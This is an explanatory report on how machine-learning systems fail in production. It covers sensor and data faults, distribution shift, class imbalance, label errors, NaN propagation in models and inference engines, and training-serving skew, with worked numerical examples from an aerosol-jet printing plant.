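# How machine-learning systems fail in their data, their AI pipeline and their computing infrastructure

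## What are the three layers, and what counts as a fault or a failure?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose parameters a computer has fitted to past examples. A machine-learning system is everything that makes the model useful in practice, and the model is commonly a small part of it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) includes the data sources, the code that transforms the data, the servers and storage, the application that uses the predictions, and the people who run the system. Any of these can go wrong after the system enters service, with very different consequences. A broken computer may stop the predictions altogether, while a faulty sensor may make them wrong without stopping them. Engineers therefore sort failures by where they begin.

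*FAIR* (Zeng, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2025) divides a factory's AI system into a data layer, an AI pipeline layer and a cyber-physical layer, and lists the hazards that threaten each. A single prediction passes through all three layers, so following a prediction is the simplest way to see what each layer contains.

### One prediction, from sensor to decision

The factory machine in *FAIR* is an aerosol jet printer, which draws electronic circuits with a fine spray of ink. An atomizer turns the ink into a mist, which travels to a print head. There a second gas stream, the sheath gas, flows around the mist and squeezes it towards the centre of the nozzle. The sheath gas also keeps droplets off the nozzle wall, where they could clog it. *Mist Flow Visualization for Round Jets in Aerosol Jet Printing* (2018) reports that the ratio of the two flows controls the size of the printed feature,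 so a disturbance in either flow can change the circuit. The circuit's electrical resistance determines whether it meets requirements.

While the machine prints, sensors record the atomizer gas flow, the sheath gas flow, the current, the nozzle's position along two axes, and its vibration. The machine-learning system uses these six traces to predict whether the circuit conforms.

The readings go first to a local database. From there they enter the AI pipeline, a chain of processing steps that ends in a prediction. In *FAIR* the chain has a data augmentation step, which makes altered copies of recorded samples so that the model has more to learn from. Next comes standardization, which puts all the variables on a common scale, and then a deep neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable parameters, assigns the class. Standardization in its usual form subtracts the variable's past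 mean μ from each reading x and divides by its past standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose sheath gas flow has averaged 50 units in past production, with a standard deviation of 2. A reading of 54 enters the network as +2. The network receives only that number, so if normal production later settles at 54, an ordinary circuit will look unusual until someone updates the mean, μ.

*FAIR* splits this computing between two places. One is the cloud, which Mell and Grance define in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* as a model for on-demand access, over a network, to a shared pool of computing resources (servers, storage, networks, applications). In the factory, the cloud trains candidate pipelines on historical data, ranks them, and sends the best ones out for use. Training takes a lot of computation because it repeats two passes over the examples many times: a forward pass that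 computes a prediction, and a backward pass that adjusts the parameters to bring the prediction closer to the right answer. Inference, which means running the trained model on new input to get a prediction, needs only the forward pass. In *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021) describe it as typical to train in the cloud and run inference close to the device.

Fog nodes are the computers close to the device. *Fog Computing Conceptual Model* (Iorga, Feldman and colleagues, 2018), published by the US standards agency NIST, places them between smart devices and central cloud services. A fog node can be a physical thing, such as a router or a server, or a virtual machine. It can respond quickly because data do not have to travel to a distant data centre and back. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends running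 inference on a processor beside the production line because the inspection system has to act in real time. That paper calls this "edge" inference, and the terms edge and fog overlap in practice. The NIST publication reserves "edge" for the layer of end devices and their users, and under its definition the processor beside the carpet line could well count as a fog node. *Cloud-Fog Automation* (Jin, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents the combination of cloud and fog as a new reference architecture for industrial automation, so the printer's arrangement is not unique to one laboratory.

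In the last steps, the cloud either runs the task itself or assigns it to a fog node. The fog node puts the new traces through the pipeline and returns "conforming" or "nonconforming" to the cloud, which uses the result for further analysis and decisions, such as whether to pull a circuit for inspection.

The data layer is the collected manufacturing data, from sensor readings to stored history. The AI pipeline layer is the processing steps, the models, and the software that ranks and deploys them. The cyber-physical layer is the fog nodes, the cloud and the network between them. Engineers generally use "cyber-physical system" for the whole combination of machinery and computer control, but Zeng and colleagues use "cyber-physical" only for the computing and communication underneath the pipeline. They put sensor faults in the data layer, even though a sensor is a physical device, because the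 damage appears in the measurements. *Robust Analysis for Resilient AI System* (Wang, Jin and Kang, 2025), a follow-up that shares one author with *FAIR*, keeps the same division.

### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish faults from failures, using standard vocabulary from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a failure occurs when that service changes from correct to incorrect. A fault is the cause, a defect or disturbance in some part of the system or its surroundings. It can produce an error, an incorrect part of the system's internal state that may then lead to a failure.

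If the printer's sheath gas sensor jams and reports the same flow for every circuit, the jam is the fault and the constant value in the database is an error. Standardization rescales that value, and the network uses it to compute a class. If enough classes come out wrong, the service fails. An error doesn't always lead to a failure. The network may give the sheath gas trace so little weight that the constant value changes no prediction, or a later correct reading may overwrite the bad one before any computation uses it. A fault can also stay dormant for months, as when a bug in the code that handles negative readings has no effect until the first negative reading arrives.

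The terms also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. The jam is a failure for the technician who looks after the sensor, because the sensor no longer measures, but it is a fault in the quality-control system that uses the sensor's readings. Avižienis and colleagues give the general rule that a component's failure causes a fault in the larger system that contains it. Here, the larger system is the one that delivers predictions.

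What counts as incorrect service when the service is a prediction? No classifier is always right, so one misjudged circuit cannot be enough. Zeng and colleagues use a threshold. They write P_t for the system's performance at time t and P_S for the lowest satisfactory level, and a failure begins when P_t falls below P_S. They measure performance over a batch of circuits by accuracy, precision and the F1 score. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. Recall is the share of bad circuits that the system finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

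F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented batch of 100 circuits, 10 are bad. The classifier flags 12 circuits, 8 of which are bad, so its precision is 8/12 (0.67), its recall is 8/10 (0.80) and its F1 score is 0.73. If the plant requires an F1 score of at least 0.75, the system has failed, even though its accuracy is 94%, with four false alarms and two misses. Whether the system has failed therefore depends on the measure and threshold the plant has chosen, and calculating either F1 or accuracy requires someone to know which circuits were truly bad.

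A failure mode is a particular way in which a service fails. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish wrong content from wrong timing, and a service that halts from one that becomes erratic. In the printing plant, these would be a wrong class, a right class that arrives too late to act on, no class, and a stream of meaningless output.

The root cause is the earliest fault in the chain whose removal would have prevented the failure. It may not be where the failure appears, so an inspector who looks only at the last step could repair the wrong thing. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI that controls physical equipment, gives the example of erroneous sensor data that distort a system's estimate of its own state. The distorted estimate changes the system's control decisions, which then have physical consequences.

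Finding the root cause takes some judgement, and Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge this by defining a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. If the flow sensor jammed because nobody cleaned it, the root cause could be the dirt or the maintenance schedule. They add that failures often turn out, on later examination, to come from several coexisting faults, and repairing any one of them might or might not have prevented the failure.

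### Seven hazards

Zeng and colleagues use the word hazard for a disturbance that can push performance below the threshold. They name seven.

| Layer | Hazard | What goes wrong | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Failed or contaminated sensors | Sensors stop measuring or measure wrongly | Missing or inaccurate readings |
| Data | Low signal-to-noise ratio | Worn or badly calibrated sensors add random variation | Real changes in the process are hard to tell from noise |
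| Data | Distribution shift | New product settings change the usual range of readings | Inputs differ from the training data |
| Data | Class imbalance | Good circuits far outnumber bad ones | High accuracy while bad circuits slip through |
| AI pipeline | Model singularity | The model's parameters or structure degenerate | Constant, extreme or undefined predictions |
| Cyber-physical | Disrupted communication | A cyber-attack clogs the network | Delays and lost data |
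| Cyber-physical | Failed fog node | Overheating, a memory leak or exhausted resources stop the computer | Downtime and missing results |

Some of these faults involve no broken part. Distribution shift follows from customisation when a plant adjusts its process for a new product, which changes the statistics of the sensor readings even though every sensor works. Carpet makers have the same problem whenever a new yarn lot or dye batch changes what the camera records as normal carpet. Class imbalance is a by-product of good manufacturing, because a well-run line makes few bad circuits for a model to learn from. Both count as faults in the broad sense of a disturbance that can lead to failure.

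Model singularity is *FAIR*'s own label for a model whose mathematics has degenerated, often because the corrections that training applies to its parameters shrank towards zero or grew without limit. At inference, such a model may output extreme values or "not a number", the marker that computers use for an undefined result. The network attack that *FAIR* refers to is a distributed denial of service, in which many machines send so much traffic that legitimate data cannot get through.

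### Failures that show and failures that do not

When a fog node overheats and shuts down, it never returns the result of the task the cloud assigned to it, and an operator or an automatic check notices. Zeng and colleagues treat such faults as trivial to spot, because the task cannot finish and its performance scores are missing.

In a silent failure, the system keeps returning answers and raises no error, but the answers are wrong or worse than before. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's engineering practice, gives an example from the Google Play app store. A table of data that fed a machine-learning system there went six months without an update, and nothing crashed. Refreshing the table raised the install rate by 2%. Zinkevich thinks this problem is more common in machine learning than in other software because a learning system adjusts to a stale table, so its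 behaviour stays reasonably good while it slowly decays. The 2% is a single figure, and the guide has no account of how Google measured it, but it gives an idea of how large an unnoticed loss can be.

The printer could fail in the same way. If the sheath gas sensor drifts slightly each week, the pipeline will keep labelling circuits on time and in the correct format, and the plant will learn of the decline only when someone measures the resistance of enough circuits to compare. Conventional monitoring does not help much because it tracks delay, throughput, availability and error rates, and Naveed and colleagues point out that all of these can stay normal while the predictions get worse.

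The term "silent failure" can confuse readers who come from reliability engineering. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a system that delivers no service at all, such as a network node that stops sending messages. They call a failure without a warning "unsignaled". In machine learning, "silent failure" means nearly the reverse, since the system keeps producing output.

The seven hazards come from manufacturing uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer. The list leaves out faults that later sections add, including those in services built on large language models, the models behind chatbots. A company that rents such a model through another firm's interface depends on software it cannot inspect. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 found that it followed instructions differently and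 wrote code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. Such a change does not trigger error-rate alarms, and this one came to light through posts on a developer forum about a week after it began.

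## What goes wrong in the data?

Data faults seldom stop a pipeline, so how long a fault lasts depends a good deal on whether the wrong values look ordinary. Broken sensors, software bugs, careless labelling and changes in what a factory or hospital does can all cause a model to make errors.

### Sensors that stick, drift or drop out

Zeng and colleagues imitated failed printer sensors by replacing one or two of ten input signals with a constant value or a steadily rising or falling trend. Six of the inputs were real traces. The other four were synthetic and had almost no bearing on quality, so a fault in one of those should do little harm.

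A constant value is hardest to notice when it is plausible. In the earlier example, sheath gas flow averaged 50 units with a standard deviation of 2. If the sensor sticks at 0, the standardized reading is −25, far outside the normal production range, and a simple range check will flag it. If the sensor sticks at 50, the standardized reading is 0, and the network classifies every circuit as if its sheath gas flow had been exactly average. It can still detect defects that show up in the other five traces, but it will miss those that show up only in the sheath gas flow.

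Range checks are also poor at catching drift. If the reading creeps up by 0.1 units a week while the true flow stays constant, the error reaches 2 units, a full standard deviation, after 20 weeks, without any single reading looking strange. The plant could recompute the mean from recent production, which would cancel most of the drift. But this would also cancel genuine changes in the gas flow, which the network's input should reflect.

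When a sensor stops reporting, the pipeline has to fill the gap, because most neural networks need a number in every position. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a model that predicts deaths in hospital from patients' records, and they filled gaps with the last known value. That makes sense for a blood test that doctors order every few days. But when a flow sensor dies, the same rule keeps repeating its last reading, which hides a fault that the gap would have made obvious.

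Missing data also misleads when the reason it is missing is related to what is being studied. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organizations, and one who works on vehicle-fleet data described this problem in crash records. The most severe impacts destroy the vehicle's recording hardware. The team could examine 10,000 crashes and believe it understood crashes while lacking the most important 10%, which the interviewee estimated account for 95% of fatal accidents. Collecting more records with the same hardware would not fill this gap.

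Some sensors work as designed and still record the wrong thing. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, report that one road-safety team's system in India could miss traffic violations if the weather moved a camera slightly. An interviewee in health care warned that a drop of oil or water can blur an image and a model may classify the blur as cancer.

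### Noise that hides the signal

Noise is random variation added to the quantity a sensor is meant to measure. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the real signal divided by the variance of the noise.

A simple example shows the effect of a low signal-to-noise ratio. Vibration is 10 units for good circuits and 12 for bad ones, half of the circuits are bad, and the sensor adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. The best rule is to call a circuit bad when the reading exceeds 11, and it fails whenever noise pushes a reading more than 1 unit the wrong way. That happens for about 2% of circuits if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 16% if it is 1, and 31% if it is 2. Retraining cannot reduce these errors, because 11 is already the best cut-off for a single reading. Averaging four independent readings does reduce them, because it halves the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging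 does not help with a stuck or drifting sensor, because its successive errors do not cancel.

Industrial data often contains noise, missing values and wrong timestamps, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Industry 4.0* (Windmann, Schieseck and colleagues, 2024), a review of 55 papers, reports and standards.

Very clean training data can also cause problems. Sambasivan and colleagues describe eye-disease models that developers trained on noise-free images to get high scores. The models failed in use when small specks of dust appeared on the images. A few of their interviewees added noisy images to the training set to prevent such failures.

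### Distribution shift

The eye-disease models met inputs unlike the ones they had learned from, which is one form of distribution shift. To separate the forms, write x for the inputs and y for the right answer. The probability of meeting a particular pair is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. Either factor can change after training.

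If the plant starts printing a product that needs more sheath gas, P(x) changes, and a flow of 54, once rare, becomes common. The gas still affects the circuit by the same physics, so P(y | x) stays the same, and the model goes wrong only if it learned too little about flows near 54. If the plant instead switches to a less conductive ink, the six traces may look the same, but they now lead to a circuit with higher resistance. P(y | x) has changed, so even a model that had learned the old relation perfectly is now wrong. Usage varies, but practitioners commonly call a change in P(x) data drift or covariate shift, and a change in P(y | x) concept drift.

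One common measure of how far the inputs have moved is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Zeng and colleagues used to control the size of the shifts they introduced. For old data with density q and new data with density p, it is

D(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] dx

The logarithm compares how likely a value is now with how likely it was before, and the integral averages that comparison over the new data. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

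Take a standardized variable whose old distribution is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the mean move by d while the variance stays at 1. The logarithm of the ratio simplifies to d·x − d²/2. The average of x over the new data is d, so

D = d² − d²/2 = d²/2

If sheath gas flow settles at 54, it has moved by two standard deviations and the divergence is 2. A move of half a standard deviation gives only 0.125. The order of p and q makes no difference here, but in general it does, so anyone who quotes a divergence should state which distribution came first.

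The divergence measures how far the inputs have moved, which is a poor guide to how much worse the predictions have become. One of the printer's four synthetic inputs could also move by two standard deviations and score 2, with little effect on the predictions if the network has learned to ignore it. The change of ink could ruin the predictions, but it would score 0 if the traces kept their distribution. No statistic calculated from the inputs alone can detect a change in P(y | x) that leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. To detect that change, someone has to measure resistance.

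True outcomes often arrive late, so it is still useful to monitor the inputs. Subasri and colleagues did this with the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector runs old and new records through a classifier trained on the old ones, then tests whether the distribution of outputs differs between the two sets. It does not use data on whether patients died. It found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, but it did find shifts at a hospital that changed how often it ran two other blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for clots).

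When BNP testing changed, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, one of the largest drops among many patient groups. AUROC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers simulated deployment on stored records rather than watching a live system. Still, the case shows that a change in testing habits can alter the data even when no instrument is broken.

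Slow changes in the data can also make a model less accurate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* covers a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers trained it on intensive-care admissions from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to admissions from 2017 to 2019. In a group of 100 patients from the later period, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in a similar group from the earlier period.

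In April 2020, a sudden shift in the data led the University of Michigan's hospital system to pause the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely installed program that alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis. The system had seen its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

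Wong and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure accuracy, so the increase in alerts does not show that the model had become inaccurate. More alerts may have been the correct response, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The relation between input and answer could also have changed, if COVID-19 produced the same vital signs as the bacterial sepsis for which many hospitals had designed their procedures. The alert counts are consistent with either explanation. They do show an extra burden on nurses, which was reason enough to pause the alerts.

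### Class imbalance

A change in how common a condition is can spoil a system even when the model performs exactly as before. Consider a classifier that catches 90% of defective items (its recall) and wrongly flags 10% of good ones (its false-alarm rate). If a share π of all items is defective, then

precision = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.1(1 − π))

The table applies this to 1,000 items at the three shares of bad circuits that Zeng and colleagues used in their experiment.

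| Share defective | Defects caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 360 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 225 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The model is the same in every row, but further down the table there are more good items that can trigger false alarms and fewer bad ones to catch. A plant that requires an F1 score of at least 0.75 would record a failure in the last row, while a plant that tracks only accuracy would see no change. If the process improved until 1% of items were defective, about one alarm in twelve would be correct, and inspectors might reasonably stop paying attention to them.

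Imbalance in the training data is a separate problem because it changes the model itself. With 90 good circuits for every 10 bad ones, a model that calls everything good is 90% accurate, and training that rewards average correctness pushes the model towards that answer. Developers can give errors on the rare class more weight, as Subasri and colleagues did for patients who died. They can also generate artificial examples of the rare class. However, one practitioner interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues pointed out that synthetic examples made from a few real ones cluster around those few and don't cover the boundary between the classes, so the model learns little more about borderline cases. Other interviewees were more positive about synthetic data. One used artificial scenarios to cover situations too rare to observe in practice, and another trusted synthetic depth measurements more than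 real outdoor ones, which were unreliable.

### Wrong labels

Supervised learning treats labels as correct. In the printing plant, they come from a resistance measurement. If the meter reads 5% too high, circuits just inside the limit are labeled "nonconforming". The model learns to reject these circuits and scores well for doing so, because the test labels come from the same meter. Random labeling errors instead tend to blur what the model learns, and they also distort its score. If 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect two-class model will appear to be 95% accurate.

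Software can check a label's format far more easily than whether the label is correct. An engineer in a study by Gopinath and colleagues works with lidar, which measures distance with laser light and produces a cloud of points in which annotators mark features such as lane lines. A line in the wrong place is still a valid line, so automatic checks accept it, and there are too many labels for people to review. The team therefore trains a first model on all the labels and runs it over the same data. It treats labels that disagree strongly with the model's output as suspect and corrects them before the next round of training.

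This finds mislabelled data on a scale that no human review could match. But the model learned from the same kind of labels, so if annotators consistently misplace one type of line, the model will learn to misplace it too, and the error won't show up as a disagreement between its output and the labels. Other interviewees insisted on keeping some human review for this sort of reason.

Correct labels can also mislead. *DC-Check* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many researchers trained models to recognise the disease in chest scans. They took their healthy examples from an existing collection without realising that all of its patients were children, while the COVID-19 scans came from adults. The models scored well because they had learned to tell adults from children, and checking individual labels would not have revealed the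 problem.

### Missing, stale and reformatted fields

Many data faults arise after measurement, when software copies, converts and joins the readings before they reach the model. Any of these steps can alter a field. If a software update switches the sheath gas flow sensor from cubic centimetres to litres per minute, an ordinary reading of 50 becomes 0.05, which standardizes to about −25. The sensor works and its reading is correct, but the network receives a meaningless input. A wrong timestamp can pair one circuit's vibration with another circuit's gas flow, and every value will still look normal. A stale field, such as the Google Play table that went six months without an update, is even harder to spot because each value in it was once correct.

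*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Google's engineers built to check for such faults. In its motivating example, a team retrains a model every day on the previous day's live requests. An engineer tidies up the software that answers those requests and introduces a bug. For some requests, a call to another system now fails and returns the error code −1, which the software stores as the value of a feature (one of the model's inputs). Because −1 is a valid integer, nothing crashes, and the model keeps answering, but with lower accuracy on the affected requests. The next day those requests become training data, and until somebody finds the bug, each new model learns from the error code as though it were a measurement.

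The paper proposes a schema as a defence, which lists each field's type, whether the field must be present, and which values it may take. If the feature is a count of past purchases, for example, the schema can require an integer of at least 0. The system checks each new batch of data against the schema before training begins. In this case the value passes the type check but fails the range check, and an engineer gets an alert that names the feature and the unexpected value. The engineer can then trace the error to the recent code change and keep the batch out of training.

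The schema's quality depends on what engineers know about the data. Writing one by hand for hundreds of features is slow, so the system proposes a first version from existing data and engineers correct it. If the error code was already in that data, the proposal may well list −1 as an acceptable value, and an engineer has to recognize the mistake and remove it. A list of permitted types and ranges also won't catch a sensor that sticks at 50, a stale table or a misplaced lane line, because the values are all allowed. Finding those errors requires comparing the data over time or with an independent measurement. Comparing the training data with the live data can also reveal training-serving skew, a mismatch between the two that arises in the pipeline.

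Bad data can also come from outside the company. Unity, which makes software for building video games, runs an advertising business. Its Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning to decide which players should see an advertisement. In Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), chief executive John Riccitiello told investors that a fault in the company's platform had made Pinpointer less accurate, and that some of the training data had lost its value, partly because Unity had taken in bad data from a large customer.

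Unity forecast that the two problems would cost it about $110 million in 2022, mostly in the second quarter. That figure includes the delay to new products while engineers worked on the repair, and it doesn't separate out the share due to the customer's data. The repair was slow because Unity had to rebuild the data, then retrain and improve the models, and then wait for customers to raise their spending again. The company also promised monitoring and alerts for future data problems, which suggests that its existing checks were inadequate.

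### Data cascades

Sambasivan and colleagues looked for data problems that enter through ordinary work in projects where errors can injure people or take away their livelihoods. Between May and July 2020 they interviewed 53 AI practitioners, 23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The projects included cancer detection, landslide mapping and lending. They use "data cascade" to mean a chain of compounding events in which a data problem causes harm later in the project and leaves a growing amount of repair work.

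Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The researchers sorted the cascades by cause:

| Cause of the cascade | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Contact with a changeable physical world | 54.7% |
| Too little expertise in the field of application | 43.4% |
| Conflicting rewards for the people involved | 32.1% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% |

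Sensor trouble and distribution shift both belong in the first row. These cascades took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always surfaced after the system was in use. A wildlife project in India is an example of the second row. Its model predicted where poachers would strike, but rangers on patrol disputed the predictions. Working through the disagreement with the rangers, the developers learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The wrong predictions could have drawn the already short-staffed rangers towards some areas and left others open to poachers.

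The interviewees attributed much of this to careful data work earning little credit. Publications and jobs reward new models, and university courses use small, tidy datasets, so people start work unprepared to build their own. Yet 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch. They also had few ways to notice problems early, because the measures they relied on, such as accuracy and F1 score, describe the whole system and cannot isolate a weakness in the dataset.

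The 92%, like the other percentages, is the share of interviewees who described such an experience, and the researchers found those interviewees through professional networks and personal contacts. It is strong evidence that data cascades are familiar in this kind of work, but it doesn't measure how often deployed systems fail. The differences between countries rest on very small groups. For example, conflicting rewards affected 57.1% of the African interviewees, or 8 of 14 people.

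Later studies cover other industries. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, and 70% had encountered problems in systems already in use. The largest group of problems, 38%, concerned the accuracy and correctness of the model's outputs. Respondents traced these to shifts in the data, changes in user behaviour, wrong formats and cases missing from the training data, though some blamed the outside language models their products depended on. Data faults therefore account for much of that 38%, but the survey does not give their exact share.

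The survey also asked how long it takes to find and fix a problem in a running system, whatever its cause. The most common answer was one or two days, from 44%, and about 40% needed three days or more. People can only time the problems they have found, so the survey may well miss the slowest faults, such as cascades that stay hidden for years.

Gopinath and colleagues interviewed practitioners between April and June 2026, who by then had further kinds of data to worry about. One described a coding agent, a program that writes software with some independence and keeps notes in a memory. The memory became corrupted, though no source dataset was at fault, and the agent responded strangely until someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. This is an early report, since only three interviewees discussed agent memory in depth and nobody has measured how often the problem occurs.

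*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do (2026)*, an interview study of practitioners in the European Union, found that the legal status of data had become part of its quality for developers of large language models. One interviewee's organisation trains on a text only if the licence or contract clearly allows it, however useful the text might be. The study also found that research had done little to connect legal status with data quality. Tools for validating data mostly serve performance and stable operation, while legal scholarship offers principles but little guidance on applying them in a particular project.

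Practitioners in Gopinath and colleagues' study also reported that separate teams owned the data sources, the models and the checks, and that no one was responsible for the whole chain. Better tools alone would not solve this problem. A defect could pass through several stages, each of which looked correct to the team in charge of it, before it showed up in the finished system's behaviour.

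## What goes wrong in the AI pipeline and the model?

Even with good data, a system can give bad predictions if its model is broken or the software around it mishandles the model's inputs. Zeng and colleagues list one hazard for this layer, model singularity. Engineers in other industries report many more, most of which raise no error.

### Model singularity

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if the parameter changed slightly. The backward pass works out the gradients from the last layer to the first, and it multiplies by another factor at every layer. In a simplified network of 50 layers that all contribute the same factor c, the gradient at the first layer is proportional to c⁵⁰:

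0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00001  1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100

With a factor of 0.8, the gradient vanishes. The early layers receive almost no correction and stay close to their random starting values, so the finished model may give nearly the same answer for every circuit. With a factor of 1.2, the gradient explodes. Each correction overshoots, the parameters grow, and the next forward pass produces even larger numbers. A standard 32-bit floating-point number cannot exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the computer records anything larger as infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), as does dividing zero by zero.

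Designers keep the factors near 1 by rescaling the values inside each layer and capping large gradients, but new designs can bring the problem back. *KDA+* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines Gated DeltaNet-2, a language-model design that carries a running memory from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next. The model multiplies that memory by a matrix at every token, so a 64,000-token text requires 64,000 multiplications. Three of 8 pretraining runs and 4 of 8 separate post-training runs ended in NaN.

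The researchers replayed one of the failed runs. The memory overflowed at token 52,736, and the undefined values then reached the model's output scores and its loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. To test whether new information was making the values in the memory grow, they stopped all writing to it after the first 64 tokens. The values kept growing, while those in the memories of two older designs shrank. Another run finished training normally although one entry in its memory had reached 3.2 × 10³⁶, about a hundredth of the overflow limit, so engineers who watched only the loss would have had little warning.

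Ordinary bugs can produce NaN too. *GEPARD* (2026), a model that generates speech, guards against batches in which every label is blank, because averaging the error over no labels means dividing zero by zero. In *Orion* (2026), a system for training models on Apple's Neural Engine chip, a file-format mismatch caused saved weights to load as garbage without an error. This bug and two others together caused NaN at the second step of training every time. Faulty hardware can also produce NaN, so ByteDance's engineers test the machines first when a loss becomes NaN, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025).

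Almost any arithmetic with NaN gives NaN, so one undefined loss makes the gradients undefined, and the next update turns the parameters into NaN. A team that monitors training will notice this quickly. A model's parameters don't change once it is in service, so they become NaN only if someone releases the result of a bad retraining run. Inference can still produce NaN from valid parameters if one of its calculations is undefined.

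Zeng and colleagues simulated a degenerate model by forcing one or two of a machine's three pipelines to give the same prediction for every circuit in a batch, and by doubling the computing time. This imitates constant output well enough, but the extra time is an assumption, since arithmetic on degenerate values need not be slower. Because the failure was simulated, the experiment cannot show how often singularity occurs in a plant.

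### How an undefined value reaches the user

*FP8, KV Cache Quantization, and the "!!!!" Bug* (viplismism, 2026) traces a NaN that arose during inference in vLLM, a program that runs language models for many users at once. To save memory, vLLM can store intermediate results as 8-bit numbers. In this case, it set the scale for those numbers from the first request it received. If the largest value in that request was 5.0, the largest value vLLM could store afterwards would be 11.2. A later request with an image might produce values of 15.3, 18.7 and 12.1, and vLLM would store all three as 11.2.

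The next step in the model subtracts the mean from a group of values and divides by their standard deviation. If the values are identical, their variance is zero, but rounding error can make the computed variance slightly negative, and taking its square root then gives NaN. The model next weighs each token against the others and divides by a sum over all of them, so a single NaN in the sum makes every weight NaN. Within one layer, the fault spreads from one token to all the tokens that use it.

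The user sees a row of exclamation marks. The program chooses the next token by scanning the scores for the highest, but any test of whether NaN is greater than another number comes out false. The scan therefore stays at its starting position, entry 0 in the vocabulary, which is "!" for the Qwen models. The engineer reports that later requests also failed until someone restarted the server, because the undefined values stayed in the cache. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a fault in number storage can cause a symptom with no obvious connection to it.

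The printer's classifier could fail less conspicuously. If its code labels a circuit "nonconforming" only when the predicted risk is greater than 0.5, a risk of NaN does not meet that condition, so the circuit is accepted as good.

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) sorted 102 bugs that produced wrong text. Garbled characters were the most common symptom (37 bugs), followed by meaningless text (20), output that differed between setups that should agree (17), answers of abnormal length (15) and endless repetition (13).

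### Training-serving skew

Most pipeline faults leave the model intact. In training-serving skew, for example, the model receives different feature values in use ("serving") than it would have received in training for the same case. Zinkevich uses the term more broadly, for any difference between performance in training and in serving, including differences caused by changes in the data.

The two sets of values often come from two programs. Training reads months of records in bulk, whereas serving handles one request at a time and has to answer quickly. Different teams may write the programs, sometimes in different languages, and small differences arise in how they compute the values.

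Suppose the printer takes 20 seconds to make a circuit. During the first 5 seconds the sheath gas is still building up and averages 26 units, after which it holds steady. The training code leaves out those 5 seconds when it averages the flow, but the serving code includes them. For a steady flow of 50, the training code reports 50, and the serving code reports

(5 × 26 + 15 × 50) / 20 = 44

With the earlier mean of 50 and standard deviation of 2, the network receives −3 instead of 0. Suppose the model has correctly learned that low sheath gas flow is risky and estimates the probability of a bad circuit as 1 / (1 + e^(3 + 1.5z)), where z is the standardized flow.

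| Steady flow | z in training | Estimated risk | z in serving | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | +2.0 | 0.002 | −1.5 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.82 |
| 46 | −2.0 | 0.50 | −4.5 | 0.98 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, the system would reject every ordinary circuit. The sensor, the stored readings and the model are all correct, and each averaging rule is reasonable by itself. A test on held-out records would not reveal the problem if those records went through the training code. A ranking measure such as AUROC would look fine even in service, because riskier circuits still get higher scores.

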